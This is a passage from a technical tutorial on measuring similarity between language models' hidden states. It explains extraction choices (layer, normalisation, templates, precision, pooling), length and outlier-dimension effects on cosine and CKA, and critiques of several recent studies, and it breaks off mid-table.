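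Two systems that do the same job can also get a misleadingly low similarity score. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle loses no information but can change the similarity of two inputs at right angles from 0 to 0.5. With only a few test inputs, a researcher could miss this difference or exaggerate it.

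### In practice

Researchers should publish the full list of inputs, and the members of each group if rows are groups, since no summary of coverage can replace these details. If the rows are categories or tasks, it also helps to redraw the set many times at the same size and report how much the gap between models varies.

Researchers need to repeat the comparison under several versions of the rule that decides which inputs are included. This takes little extra computation if they plan for it. They can run the model once on all the inputs the loosest rule admits, then apply stricter rules by filtering the stored vectors. To do this, they must store each input's identity and length with its vector. Khaous and Wisniewski had not done so, and could therefore test different rules on only eight representations instead of 27. Reporting every model's score under every rule lets readers see whether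 the scores moved together or apart. For text, the rules to vary include minimum and maximum length, the removal of near-duplicates, and any filter based on whether models answer correctly.

When two features of the inputs tend to vary together, such as topic and sentence length, sampling more inputs from the same source won't separate them. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, 2024) recommends altering the images to break such links. Wu and Khosla do something similar for text, using sentences that hold one property fixed while others vary.

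A comparison should test the same models on a broad set of inputs and at least one narrow set of the same size, such as a thousand sentences on many subjects and a thousand on contract law. If two models' representations are similar on the broad set but much less similar on the narrow one, the results support the claim that the models separate subjects in the same way, but not that they represent contract law alike.

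## Choosing the layer, the prompt and the numerical precision

After choosing the inputs, the researcher runs them through each model and saves the hidden states. The extraction protocol is the set of choices about how to turn a text into one vector per layer. Some of these choices have a right answer that a short test can confirm, but others have more than one reasonable option. Two reasonable protocols can give almost unrelated results for the same model.

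### Where to read, and how to count

In most transformers, a layer changes the residual stream twice. The attention part adds its output first, then the feed-forward part takes the result as input and adds its own output. A researcher can measure the stream before the layer, between the two additions or after the layer, or measure only what the layer added instead of the running total. Most comparisons use the stream after the layer. This is also the easiest point to match across models, because some models, such as GPT-J, have no state between the two additions, since both parts receive the same input.

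Layer numbering also differs between libraries. Most researchers run open models with the Transformers library, which can return a list of hidden states. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, this list contains the output of the embeddings and of every layer, so a 28-layer model gives 29 entries, numbered 0 to 28. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting models' internals, numbers the layers themselves from 0, so its layer 11 is the twelfth layer and corresponds to entry 12 in the Transformers list. Someone who reads number 11 from both libraries gets vectors that are one layer apart, and may not notice because neighbouring layers are usually similar.

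Layer numbering can change even within one author's work. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured a 24-layer model at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, which only makes sense if the first layer is number 1. A follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), numbers its layers from 0. "Layer 12" therefore seems to mean the state after 12 layers in the first study and after 13 in the second.

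### The last stored state

Before predicting the next token, a transformer normalises the final hidden state. Many recent models do this by dividing the vector x by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each column i by a learned weight g(i):

y(i) = g(i) x(i) / √(mean of x²)

Hugging Face warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states doesn't always match the model's final output, because some models normalise that output. So the last entry can be the residual stream in one model and a normalised version of it in another.

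Normalising only the last hidden state affects both lengths and angles. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of GPT-2 XL's hidden states grows exponentially over its 48 layers. Normalising only the last state would interrupt that growth with a jump that no layer produced. The normalisation's learned weights also change the angles. For example, the vectors (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98. If the weights are 10 and 1, the vectors become (10, 10) and (−10, 10), up to a common scale, and their cosine is 0. Because the weights stretch one column more than the other, even a measure that ignores rotation and uniform scaling can give a different score.

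Normalised states are legitimate to study, since the model uses them to make its predictions, but mixing them with unnormalised ones is a mistake. Reading the second-to-last layer, as Wu and Khosla mostly do, avoids the problem.

Jeong's earlier study may contain an example. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the average cosine between 20 emotion vectors was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.36 halfway, 0.41 at three quarters and 0.93 at the end. (A lower cosine means the vectors are further apart.) Jeong attributes the final rise to features that serve next-token prediction. That is plausible, but normalisation may also have altered this last value.

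### Relative depth

Layer 20 is halfway through a 40-layer model but more than two-thirds of the way through a 28-layer one. Comparisons across models therefore usually use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the number of layers. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of eight models with the models' own word associations. When they averaged across models by layer number, agreement in one condition peaked at layer 42, but only one of the models has 42 layers, so the average at that layer reflects a single model. By relative depth, agreement peaked at about 72%.

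Any confusion about layer numbering also affects relative depth. Jeong's follow-up gives layer 11 of 28 as 39.3%, but twelve layers have run by then, which is 42.9%. Using the same relative depth also doesn't guarantee that two models are at the same stage of processing. In that study, the layer that best separated the emotions ranged from 35% to 58% of the way through the model.

Jeong chooses that layer by subtracting the average of the 21 emotion vectors from each of them, then picking the layer where their average pairwise cosine is lowest. For 21 vectors, this average can't fall below −1/20. Because the vectors sum to zero after the subtraction, they reach that minimum whenever they all have the same length, even if several emotions have identical vectors. The rule may therefore partly favor layers where the vectors have similar lengths. Reporting the whole curve over layers is safer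 than relying on one selected layer.

The choice of layer can also reverse a result. Wu and Khosla gave one model intact sentences and the other either paraphrases or the same words in scrambled order. At the second-to-last layer, agreement between the models was 0.44 for paraphrases and 0.22 for scrambled sentences. At the first layer, agreement was higher for scrambled sentences than for paraphrases, presumably because early layers mostly reflect which words are present. However, sentences that shared one grammatical form gave the lowest agreement of the study's five sentence classes at every depth.

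### Special tokens and chat templates

A tokenizer often adds tokens that are not in the text, such as a marker for the beginning, and their hidden states can be very unusual. The end-of-text token in GPT-2 XL was so different that a study of vector lengths excluded it from its averages. Suppose a text has 19 ordinary tokens and one special token whose vector is 100 times as long. The special token then dominates the average of the 20 vectors. This effect is stronger in short texts than in long ones, which makes texts of similar length look alike. Wu and Khosla exclude special tokens and padding, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length.

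Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which puts markers around each turn and may add a default instruction. If the researcher applies the template and keeps the last token's vector, that vector may come from a marker that opens the model's turn instead of from the last word of the text. Some templates insert the current date, so the same input can produce different tokens on different days. Applying a template and then tokenizing the result as ordinary text can also add a second beginning-of-text marker.

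Base models usually have no chat template, so a comparison between a base model and its chat version needs to use the same plain text for both. Otherwise, the measured difference includes the effect of the format. Running the chat version again with its template can show how much the template changes its representations.

### Software libraries

Two libraries can run the same model and return different hidden states. The older loader in TransformerLens changes the model's weights by default, while the recommended loader in version 3 leaves them unchanged. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* describes one of these changes, which centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so the values in each hidden state average zero.

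Subtracting each hidden state's average from its components has no effect on predictions in a model like GPT-2, because the normalisation steps subtract that average anyway. It changes cosine similarities between hidden states, but not the distance that Wu and Khosla use (one minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors), because computing a correlation also subtracts each vector's average.

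The older loader also folds normalisation weights into the next weight matrix. The tutorial for Tuned Lens, a tool that reads predictions from intermediate layers, turns this folding off because the tool applies the final normalisation itself. The published protocol should include the library's version and settings.

Jeong's follow-up needed two libraries because TransformerLens did not support all of its models. To check that they agreed, Jeong extracted the 21 emotion vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with both. The average cosine between matching vectors was 0.999998, and the two tables of pairwise similarities correlated at 0.99999. This is strong evidence that the layer numbers matched, but the check covered only one layer, slightly before the middle of one model, so it could not detect a difference in final normalisation. It also did not test centring, which is applied to models like GPT-2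 but not to Llama, because Llama's normalisation doesn't subtract the average and centring would change its predictions.

### Numerical precision

Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory, usually in one of two formats, fp16 or bf16. Fp16 keeps about three significant digits but can't represent anything above 65,504. Bf16 has a far larger range but keeps fewer digits. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.25 apart, so a column that varies by 0.1 around 40 can come out constant. Converting the vectors to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits, but it prevents further loss when computing averages and distances.

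In Jeong's follow-up, the base version of Gemma-3 1B produced invalid values in 16-bit precision (fp16) from about layer 12 of 26 onwards. The selected layer, layer 9, came before the failure, but Jeong could not say how much of this model's extreme anisotropy (0.997) was real. A 1-billion-parameter model needs only about 4 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, so this would be easy to check.

INT8 typically stores the model's weights as 8-bit integers with scaling factors. This halves the memory again, but it changes the model itself as well as rounding its results.

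### Tests to run first

Most of these errors show up on a handful of inputs.

| Choice | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the layer | Add the attention and feed-forward contributions to the state before the layer | The sum equals the state after the layer |
| Layer number | Record the twelfth layer's output directly and compare it with entries 11, 12 and 13 | Only entry 12 matches |
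| Final normalisation | Multiply the last entry by the matrix that produces the token scores | It gives the model's own scores only if the entry is already normalised |
| Special tokens and template | Turn the selected tokens back into text | They spell the intended words, with no stray markers |
| Padding | Run a short text alone, then in a batch with a long one | The vectors match up to rounding |
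| Token position | Add a sentence to the end of the text | In a left-to-right model, earlier states stay the same |
| Library | Compare raw values at the first, middle and last layers | They match up to rounding |
| Precision | Run the same texts in 32-bit and in the format used | No invalid values, and nearly the same pairwise similarities |

The test on selected tokens catches string-matching errors as well as stray markers. For example, a program that searches for the last "put" in a prompt ending with "output:" will select the wrong token. For the library test, raw values are better than cosines because cosines hide differences in scale.

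No such test exists for relative depth or for the wording of the prompt, because neither has a single correct value.

### Twelve models under one protocol

Jeong's follow-up shows how much models can agree when they are all measured with the same protocol. It covers six model families, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave every model the same short passages, which conveyed 21 emotions (one of them "neutral"). Jeong took the hidden state of each passage's last token, averaged these states for each emotion and subtracted the overall average. This gave 21 vectors and 210 pairwise cosines per model, and Jeong compared the cosines between models by rank correlation.

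Among the instruction-tuned models of five families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. The highest was between two generations of Llama. Each base model in these families correlated with its own instruction-tuned version at 0.92 or more. Two models that behaved in opposite ways under pressure from users still had similar emotion geometry, with a correlation of 0.81.

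These numbers are high for models of such different sizes, but using the same passages for every model probably raises them. If the "sad" and "gloomy" passages happen to use similar words, those two emotions will look close in every model. The result shows that the models organise these passages alike; to test whether this holds for the emotions themselves, one could give each model a different half of the passages.

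Gemma-3 1B was the exception. Its instruction-tuned version correlated with the other five families at 0.53 to 0.63, while its base version correlated at about 0.2 with every model, including its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong suggests that instruction tuning gave the model most of its emotion geometry. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on one model whose numerical problems are unresolved.

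Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting each model's background similarity from its table of cosines and dividing by the table's spread. This can't change the correlation between two models' tables, because correlation is unaffected by shifting either table or rescaling it by a positive factor. A correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are computed, for example by subtracting the vectors' mean.

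### Given passages and generated stories

The same study also measured emotion in Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in a second way. The models wrote stories about each emotion, and Jeong recorded the hidden state halfway through each story. Jeong calls reading a given passage "comprehension" and writing a story "generation". Each correlation below compares one model's emotion geometry under two protocols.

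| Protocols compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Given passages and generated stories, both fp16 | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Generated stories in fp16 and in INT8 | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Generated stories under two sets of eight settings | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Given passages in fp16 and generated stories in INT8 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

So two protocols applied to Mistral agreed far less than two different models did under one protocol. It is less clear why.

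The first comparison changes the token position, the layer and the baseline as well as the source of the text. The measurement for the passages uses the last token and the selected layer, with the average over all emotions as the baseline. The measurement for the stories uses the midpoint and the middle layer, with a neutral baseline. Any of these differences could contribute to the low correlation.

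In the second comparison, each version of the model wrote its own stories. A small rounding difference can change one word, and the story then continues differently. The comparison therefore combines the effect of precision on the hidden states with its effect on the text, although Jeong treats it as a test of precision alone because all other settings matched. Running the same fixed passages in fp16 and INT8 would separate the two effects. Without that test, the 0.215 figure does not isolate the damage that INT8 does to Mistral's representations.

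The third comparison has the most striking numbers and is the hardest to interpret. The two sets of settings differed in all of the following:

- five prompt templates or one
- ten stories or one
- always choosing the likeliest next token, or sampling at random
- a limit of 256 tokens or 100
- the midpoint of the story or its last token
- the middle layer or the selected layer
- with or without the chat template
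- subtracting a neutral baseline or the average over all emotions

Jeong changed all eight settings at once, so the result can't show which of them matter. The second setting alone might explain the result. If one randomly sampled story represents each emotion, the vector may depend on that story's final word as much as on the emotion. The paper is inconsistent about whether the second run used INT8 or fp16. It was most likely fp16, because the INT8 run gave 0.215 for Mistral against the same reference, not 0.019.

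The last row suggests that noise is part of the explanation. For Mistral, the given passages agreed better with the INT8 stories (0.409) than with the fp16 stories (0.091), even though the INT8 comparison changes one more variable. An unusually noisy fp16 story run, which also appears in the second and third rows, would explain this. The run may have had little variety. A model that always chooses the likeliest token writes the same story whenever it gets the same prompt, so the 50 stories from five templates could include only five different ones.

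Repeating each protocol with fresh texts would settle this. If one protocol's results correlate with those of its repeat at r₁, and another's at r₂, noise limits the expected correlation between the two protocols' results to roughly √(r₁r₂). With repeat correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the limit is 0.52, even if both protocols measure the same thing.

The earlier study favoured generation because it separated the emotions better in all seven models where both methods were available. Jeong now limits that conclusion to the earlier study's settings, which seems right. Differences between stories can also push emotion vectors apart, so better separation is not evidence of a more accurate measurement.

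### One word in four contexts

Schiekiera and colleagues give a cleaner picture of what the prompt does, because the word they measure stays the same while the text around it changes. They took 5,000 common English nouns and eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded each noun's hidden states in four contexts:

- 50 ordinary sentences from the web, averaged
- the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
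- the instructions for a forced-choice task, without the list of candidates
- the instructions for a free-association task

Schiekiera and colleagues also had the models perform the two tasks, over 17 million trials in all. In forced choice, the model saw a noun and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related. In free association, it named five words that came to mind. Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if the model gives similar responses to them. For every layer except the embeddings, they correlated these behavioural similarities with the similarities between hidden states. They also correlated them with similarities from two older sources of word vectors, FastText and BERT, and with the average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models.

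| Hidden states compared with | Averaged sentences | The three fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The other seven models | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Forced choice | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 |
| FastText | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 |
| BERT | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The rows rank in the same order in all four contexts. Forced choice always matched the hidden states much better than free association did. The order of FastText and free association is much less certain, because the gap between them was as small as 0.01.

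The size of the scores did depend on the context. Mean agreement with forced choice rose from 0.35 with averaged sentences to 0.46 with the task instructions. A likely reason is that a fixed prompt surrounds every noun with the same words. In web sentences, part of the distance between two nouns comes from differences in the topics of their sentences, and averaging 50 sentences doesn't remove topics that usually go with a word. The match between the prompt and the task is a less likely explanation, because the free-association instructions also gave 0.46 and agreement with FastText and BERT rose too.

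The layer that agreed best with forced choice also changed, from about 30% of the way through the model with the fixed prompts to 72% of the way through with averaged sentences. A study of only one layer could therefore reach a different conclusion about the effect of context depending on the layer chosen.

The first row matters most for comparisons between models. Agreement between the same models on the same nouns is 0.57 or 0.80, depending on the surrounding text. If one study uses web sentences and another uses a fixed prompt, readers can learn little about the models by comparing the two studies' scores.

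### Errors and alternatives

When two protocols disagree, the first step is to check whether either is wrong, meaning that its code doesn't match its description. If the description specifies "after the twelfth layer" and the code reads the eleventh, the result is wrong even if the numbers look reasonable. The remedy is to correct the code and rerun the extraction. Averaging the two results or presenting them as a robustness check would make no sense.

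A model's state after reading someone else's sad story may differ in geometry from its state halfway through writing one. If the pipelines for comprehension and generation both pass their tests and each gives consistent results when repeated, low agreement between them is a finding about the model. The researcher should report both results and restrict each conclusion to what its protocol measures. For example, a study that used only given passages can't support a claim as broad as "these models represent emotions alike."

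Researchers who repeat part of a panel under a second protocol should change one setting at a time to see which one matters. The prompt and the layer are the best ones to vary, since changing each has altered published results. Researchers should compare precisions separately, on fixed texts, especially when memory limits force them to run the larger models in INT8 and the smaller ones in fp16. Jeong's earlier study used this mix because its graphics card had 12 gigabytes of memory, and a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 in fp16. In such a design, the difference in precision could account for an apparent effect of model size.

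## Reducing many tokens to one vector

A text of 20 tokens still has 20 hidden states at the chosen layer. Pooling turns them into one row of the representation matrix. For hidden states h₁ to hₙ, the common rules are:

- last token: keep hₙ
- mean: (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n
- max: in each dimension, keep the largest value that any token has there

In a left-to-right model, causal attention lets a token's state depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "The bank beside the river flooded", the state for "bank" can't reflect the word "river". Last-token pooling uses the final token's state because it is the only one that can depend on the whole text. However, the model also uses that state to predict the next token, so the vector may reflect what is likely to come next as much as the text itself.

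Mean pooling gives early states, which are computed from little context, the same weight as late ones. The first token has nothing before it, so its state is the same in every text that starts with that token.

Max pooling can combine values from many different tokens into a vector that the model never computed. The result also depends on the coordinate axes. If two tokens have states (1, 0) and (0, 1), their maximum is (1, 1), with length 1.41. After a 45-degree rotation, the states are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their maximum has length 1. The mean has length 0.71 in both cases. Because pooling comes first, a measure that ignores rotation can't remove this dependence. The maximum also grows with the number of tokens. For independent standard normal values, it averages about 1.5 over 10 tokens and 2.5 over 100.

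Comparing hidden states token by token avoids pooling, but it only works if the tokens line up. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states for clean text and the same text with typos. A typo can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so token 40 may cover different text in each version. Cutting both versions to 128 tokens made the matrices the same size but did not realign the tokens, so the scores partly reflect this misalignment.

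### No rule wins everywhere

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested pooling on text that a model generates. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and had it generate 128 tokens. They then used a bias-corrected version of CKA to measure how closely the similarities among the model's caption vectors matched those among an image model's vectors for the pictures.

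| Pooling of the generated tokens | CKA with image embeddings |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.41 |
| Max | 0.35 |
| Attention pooling | 0.29 |
| Best single token | 0.29 |

Averaging the prompt's own tokens gave only 0.184, no better than using a single token near the end of the prompt. This fits with causal attention, since late tokens can attend to the whole caption and averaging mixes in earlier tokens that can't.

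Averaging might raise a score simply by reducing noise. To test this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors. The clean averages scored higher than the noisy ones when captions and images matched, but not when the pairs were shuffled.

The gap between 0.410 and 0.184 probably overstates the benefit of generating text. Both numbers come from the final layer, but the same study found that prompt tokens align best with images at intermediate layers.

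Generated text also complicates comparisons between models. When Qwen3 processed text written by OLMo-3, the alignment rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that later tokens contradicted facts Qwen3 had learned. In one example, OLMo-3's text placed a Dublin power station in Canada. If each model writes its own text, a difference between their averages may come from the texts as well as the representations.

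The last generated token did worst in a nearest-neighbour test. Its ten nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the images by 3%, compared with 12% for the mean of the generated tokens. A likely reason is that generation stopped after 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, so the last token was arbitrary.

The last position can do much better when the prompt is designed for it. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had sorted into 28 categories. They grouped the hidden states into 28 clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The final position scored 0.171, compared with 0.045 for the average over the comment's tokens and 0.042 for the average over the whole prompt. At the final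 position the model is about to name the emotion, so this vector reflects the question as well as the comment. Giving the model the comment without the question lowered the score to 0.106.

Averages may still contain information about emotion despite their low scores, because clustering groups texts by whatever varies most, which could be topic or length. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the vectors, can find a weaker pattern. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes on four models to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance issues. Last-token pooling gave the best result for environmental issues, and max pooling gave the best results for social and governance issues.

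They also built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of relevant sentences. The score of a probe on averaged states had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with that number. Using whichever pooling rule had classified single sentences best gave 0.61 to 0.89. There is a simple reason for averaging to do well here. For a linear probe with weights w,

w · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n = (w · h₁ + … + w · hₙ)/n

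so the paragraph's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and each relevant sentence adds to it. With max pooling, one relevant sentence may already set the highest value in a dimension, and a second then adds little.

Researchers can also choose a token for its role in the sentence. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, extracted negation directions from the first token of the negated verb and from the final token of the sentence. They used the verb token for their tests with sparse features because it had given more consistent control over the model's translations in preliminary experiments. Using the verb token suits a question about negation but not one about whole documents.

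The method for reducing many tokens to one vector should depend on the claim. Use of the last token's vector suits claims about how a model responds to a question, the mean across tokens suits claims about what a text contains overall, and the vector at a chosen token suits claims about a particular word or construction.

### Why longer texts look more alike

Mean pooling makes cosine similarity depend on length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's hidden state as a shared direction plus noise:

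h = μ + σε

We can model each token's vector as μ + σε, where μ is the same for every token and ε is random noise with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged but reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√n in each dimension. The squared length of the averaged vector is therefore about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n.

Now take two unrelated texts with m and n tokens. Their noise is independent, so it contributes almost nothing to the inner product, which is about ‖μ‖². Dividing by the two lengths gives

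cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

The cosine rises with both m and n, even though the texts are unrelated. The paper's simulation uses d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, so ρ is about 41.

| Tokens in first text | Tokens in second text | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 333 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.96 |

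To see how much this matters, Mitra and Kumar used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had reported that code models represent other languages in a Python-like way. Python proximity measures this as a language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages. In four code models, the ratio of the shorter to the longer token count explained 52 to 75% of the variance in Python proximity across problems.

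In CodeLlama-7B, the standardised regression coefficient for this ratio was +0.86 with cosine similarity and −0.37 with CKA. The regression explained 72% of the variance with cosine similarity and 13% with CKA. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for sentences translated between English and French, and 33% for English and German. With CKA, it explained less than 1% for both language pairs.

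### Checking the argument about Python

The basic length effect is sound, but several of the paper's conclusions don't follow from it. The checks below are unpublished analysis based on the paper's formulas and methods.

Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looks similar to other languages because its code is compact, but by their formula, shorter texts have lower cosines. Suppose a Python solution has 100 tokens and the solutions in the other three languages have 150 each. With the values above, Python's expected cosine with each of the others is 0.75, while the others' expected cosine with one another is 0.79. Python proximity is about −0.04, so compactness makes Python look less similar. The positive coefficient is consistent with this because proximity rises towards zero as the lengths become equal. Length may well explain why proximity varies between problems, but by this formula it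 can't explain why Python would look close on average.

The simulation has a similar problem. As described, it pairs a text of 100 tokens with one of 100/r tokens, where r is the length ratio, between 0.3 and 1. The second text is therefore the longer one, and the expected cosine falls from 0.79 to 0.71 as r rises, which is the opposite of the relationship in the code models.

The effect of length is largest at intermediate anisotropy, although the paper also states that it grows with anisotropy. ρ is the noise relative to the shared direction, so it falls as anisotropy rises. If all the states point the same way, every cosine is near 1 whatever the length, and with no shared direction, every cosine between unrelated texts is near 0. In the simulation, the average cosine between single tokens is 0.02, far below the 0.86 to 0.99 that Holmström and colleagues found in real models. At an average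 of 0.90, the formula gives a cosine of 0.996 for two texts of 30 tokens and 0.999 for two of 100. Length can still explain most of the variance in cosine, but the differences it explains may be tiny.

The sign change under CKA may not come from the measure alone, because the data also change. The cosines use averages over all tokens, whereas the CKA scores use only tokens that appear in both texts. Mitra and Kumar also report a coefficient of +0.51 for the RV coefficient, an older statistic. On the same centred data, the RV coefficient and linear CKA have the same formula, so their opposite signs must come from a difference in how the data were prepared.

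One such difference could be centring. The paper's CKA formula omits it, and the text justifies ignoring μ by incorrectly claiming that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear map. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains that rotation and uniform rescaling leave linear CKA unchanged. But if a representation has two uncorrelated columns with equal variance, stretching one of them tenfold lowers its CKA with the original from 1 to 0.71. Adding μ to every vector isn't a linear map, and it leaves CKA unchanged only because of the centring step.

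Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B and describe the convergence as almost complete. They required only three shared tokens per sentence pair, and CKA's chance level depends on the number of inputs. For n unrelated random vectors in d dimensions, the expected CKA is about d/(d + n), which is 0.9993 for three tokens in Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions. Real hidden states are less evenly spread than random vectors, which lowers this figure, but a score of 0.9997 on so few tokens is very weak evidence of convergence.

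### Length effects between models

Length can also make two models look alike. This too is an inference from the noise model. If two pooled texts have m and n tokens, the expected squared distance between them is

σ²d (1/m + 1/n)

Suppose three unrelated texts have 10, 20 and 40 tokens. The squared distance is largest between the first and second (0.15σ²d), followed by the first and third (0.125σ²d) and the second and third (0.075σ²d). Another model with a different σ and d gives distances in the same order and proportions. RSA on these distances would therefore give a strong correlation between the two models, even if their representations had nothing in common except the effect of text length.

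In real texts, the noise shrinks more slowly than 1/√n because neighbouring tokens have related states. That weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

Subtracting the average vector before computing cosines helps, because unrelated texts then have an expected cosine of zero at any length. It doesn't make related texts comparable across lengths, however. If two translations share a content vector of length 5, their expected cosine after centring is

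25 / (25 + σ²d/n)

With σ = 1 and d = 4,096, this is 0.38 for 100-token texts and 0.15 for 30-token texts. Short translations would therefore look less alike than long ones even if the model represented their content equally well.

Mitra and Kumar recommend reporting token counts and comparing texts of matched length, which would address both problems. Another option is to average the same number of tokens from every text, but this ignores part of the longer ones.

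### The first token and outlier dimensions

In real models, a few values are vastly larger than the rest, whereas so far every dimension has had the same amount of noise. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier definition, by which a model has massive activations if its largest hidden-state value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These values occur in a few fixed dimensions and usually at a few tokens, especially the first. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, they also appeared at ordinary words such as "cold".

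Leaving out the start token that many tokenizers add can change the result. Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models had massive activations with the start token but none without it.

Massive activations seem to work as constants that some models rely on. Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama-3.2-1B, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9 to over 6,000. Setting them to their average value over other texts left perplexity at 9. So the values were necessary but carried almost no information about the particular text. In other models, including Falcon-2-11B, setting them to zero did little harm.

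The unusually large values at the first token are also hard to prevent by changing a model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for producing their answers, and the models developed the same large first-token values inside that channel.

The size of hidden-state values varies widely between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded hidden states at words in ordinary sentences. The largest values were about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few directions accounted for over 90% of the variance, which was not the case in Llama, Gemma or OLMo-2.

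The start token may explain this. The tokenizers for GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia don't add one by default, so the outsized state falls on the first real word. Llama and Gemma's tokenizers do add one, so the outsized state falls on the start token, and a study that measures only real words misses it. OLMo-2's tokenizer doesn't add one either, but Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in the OLMo-2 model they tested. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent difference in geometry between these families comes from their tokenizers.

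With mean pooling, an outsized first state has the same effect as the long special token in the previous section, because its contribution to the average depends on the text's length. A value of 8,000 adds 400 to the average of a 20-token text but 200 to that of a 40-token text. Centring can't remove the effect, because the contribution differs from text to text. Max pooling keeps a value of +8,000 at full size and drops one of −8,000. Last-token pooling avoids the first state unless the text has only one token.

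The first token's state may also have contributed to the CKA of 0.9997. A start token would count as shared by the English and French sentences, and its state would be identical in both. If that state is also far larger than the others, it alone can push the score close to 1.

### How one dimension can decide the score

An outlier dimension has an even greater influence on CKA than its share of the variance suggests. Suppose two models have the same set of independent dimensions, with variances v₁, v₂ and so on, and dimension i in one model has correlation rᵢ with dimension i in the other. With many inputs,

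CKA = (v₁²r₁² + v₂²r₂² + …) / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

CKA squares the variances, so high-variance dimensions count disproportionately. Suppose two models each have 100 dimensions with variance 1 and one dimension with variance 900. If the models share only the high-variance dimension and the other 100 are unrelated, CKA is 810,000/810,100, or 0.9999. If the 100 ordinary dimensions are identical and the high-variance one is unrelated, CKA is 100/810,100, or 0.0001.

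An outlier dimension can dominate CKA without being this extreme. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% depending on the model. The paper reasonably calls this moderate, but in a 4,096-dimensional model, a dimension with 9% of the variance would have 98% of the weight in CKA if the other 91% were spread evenly. Real variance is less evenly spread, so the true weight would be lower.

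*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the result can be. The paper compares Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much weaker model trained to imitate it. Before this training, the CKA between the two models' middle layers was already about 0.98 to 0.99 and varied little between pairs of layers. A few massive dimensions dominated these scores. The largest dimension's average size was 47 times the median in the smaller model and 57 times the median in the larger one.

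Yang and colleagues then removed the largest 1% of dimensions from each model, 20 in one and 25 in the other. After that, the best-matching layers were closer to the same relative depth, although some of the larger model's layers still had no good match in the other model. In a separate comparison that first mapped one model's states onto the other's, removing these dimensions lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.88 to 0.29.

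### Comparing the remedies

Dropping the first position is the simplest remedy, and the only one here applied before averaging. This discards nothing about the text if the model has a start token, but otherwise it removes the first real word, which matters more in short texts. It also leaves in any massive activations at full stops or other words.

The other remedies change the vectors after pooling. The table shows them applied to the two invented models with a large dimension. In the first case the models share only that dimension, and in the second they share everything except that dimension.

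| Remedy | CKA, only the large dimension shared | CKA, all the others shared | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |
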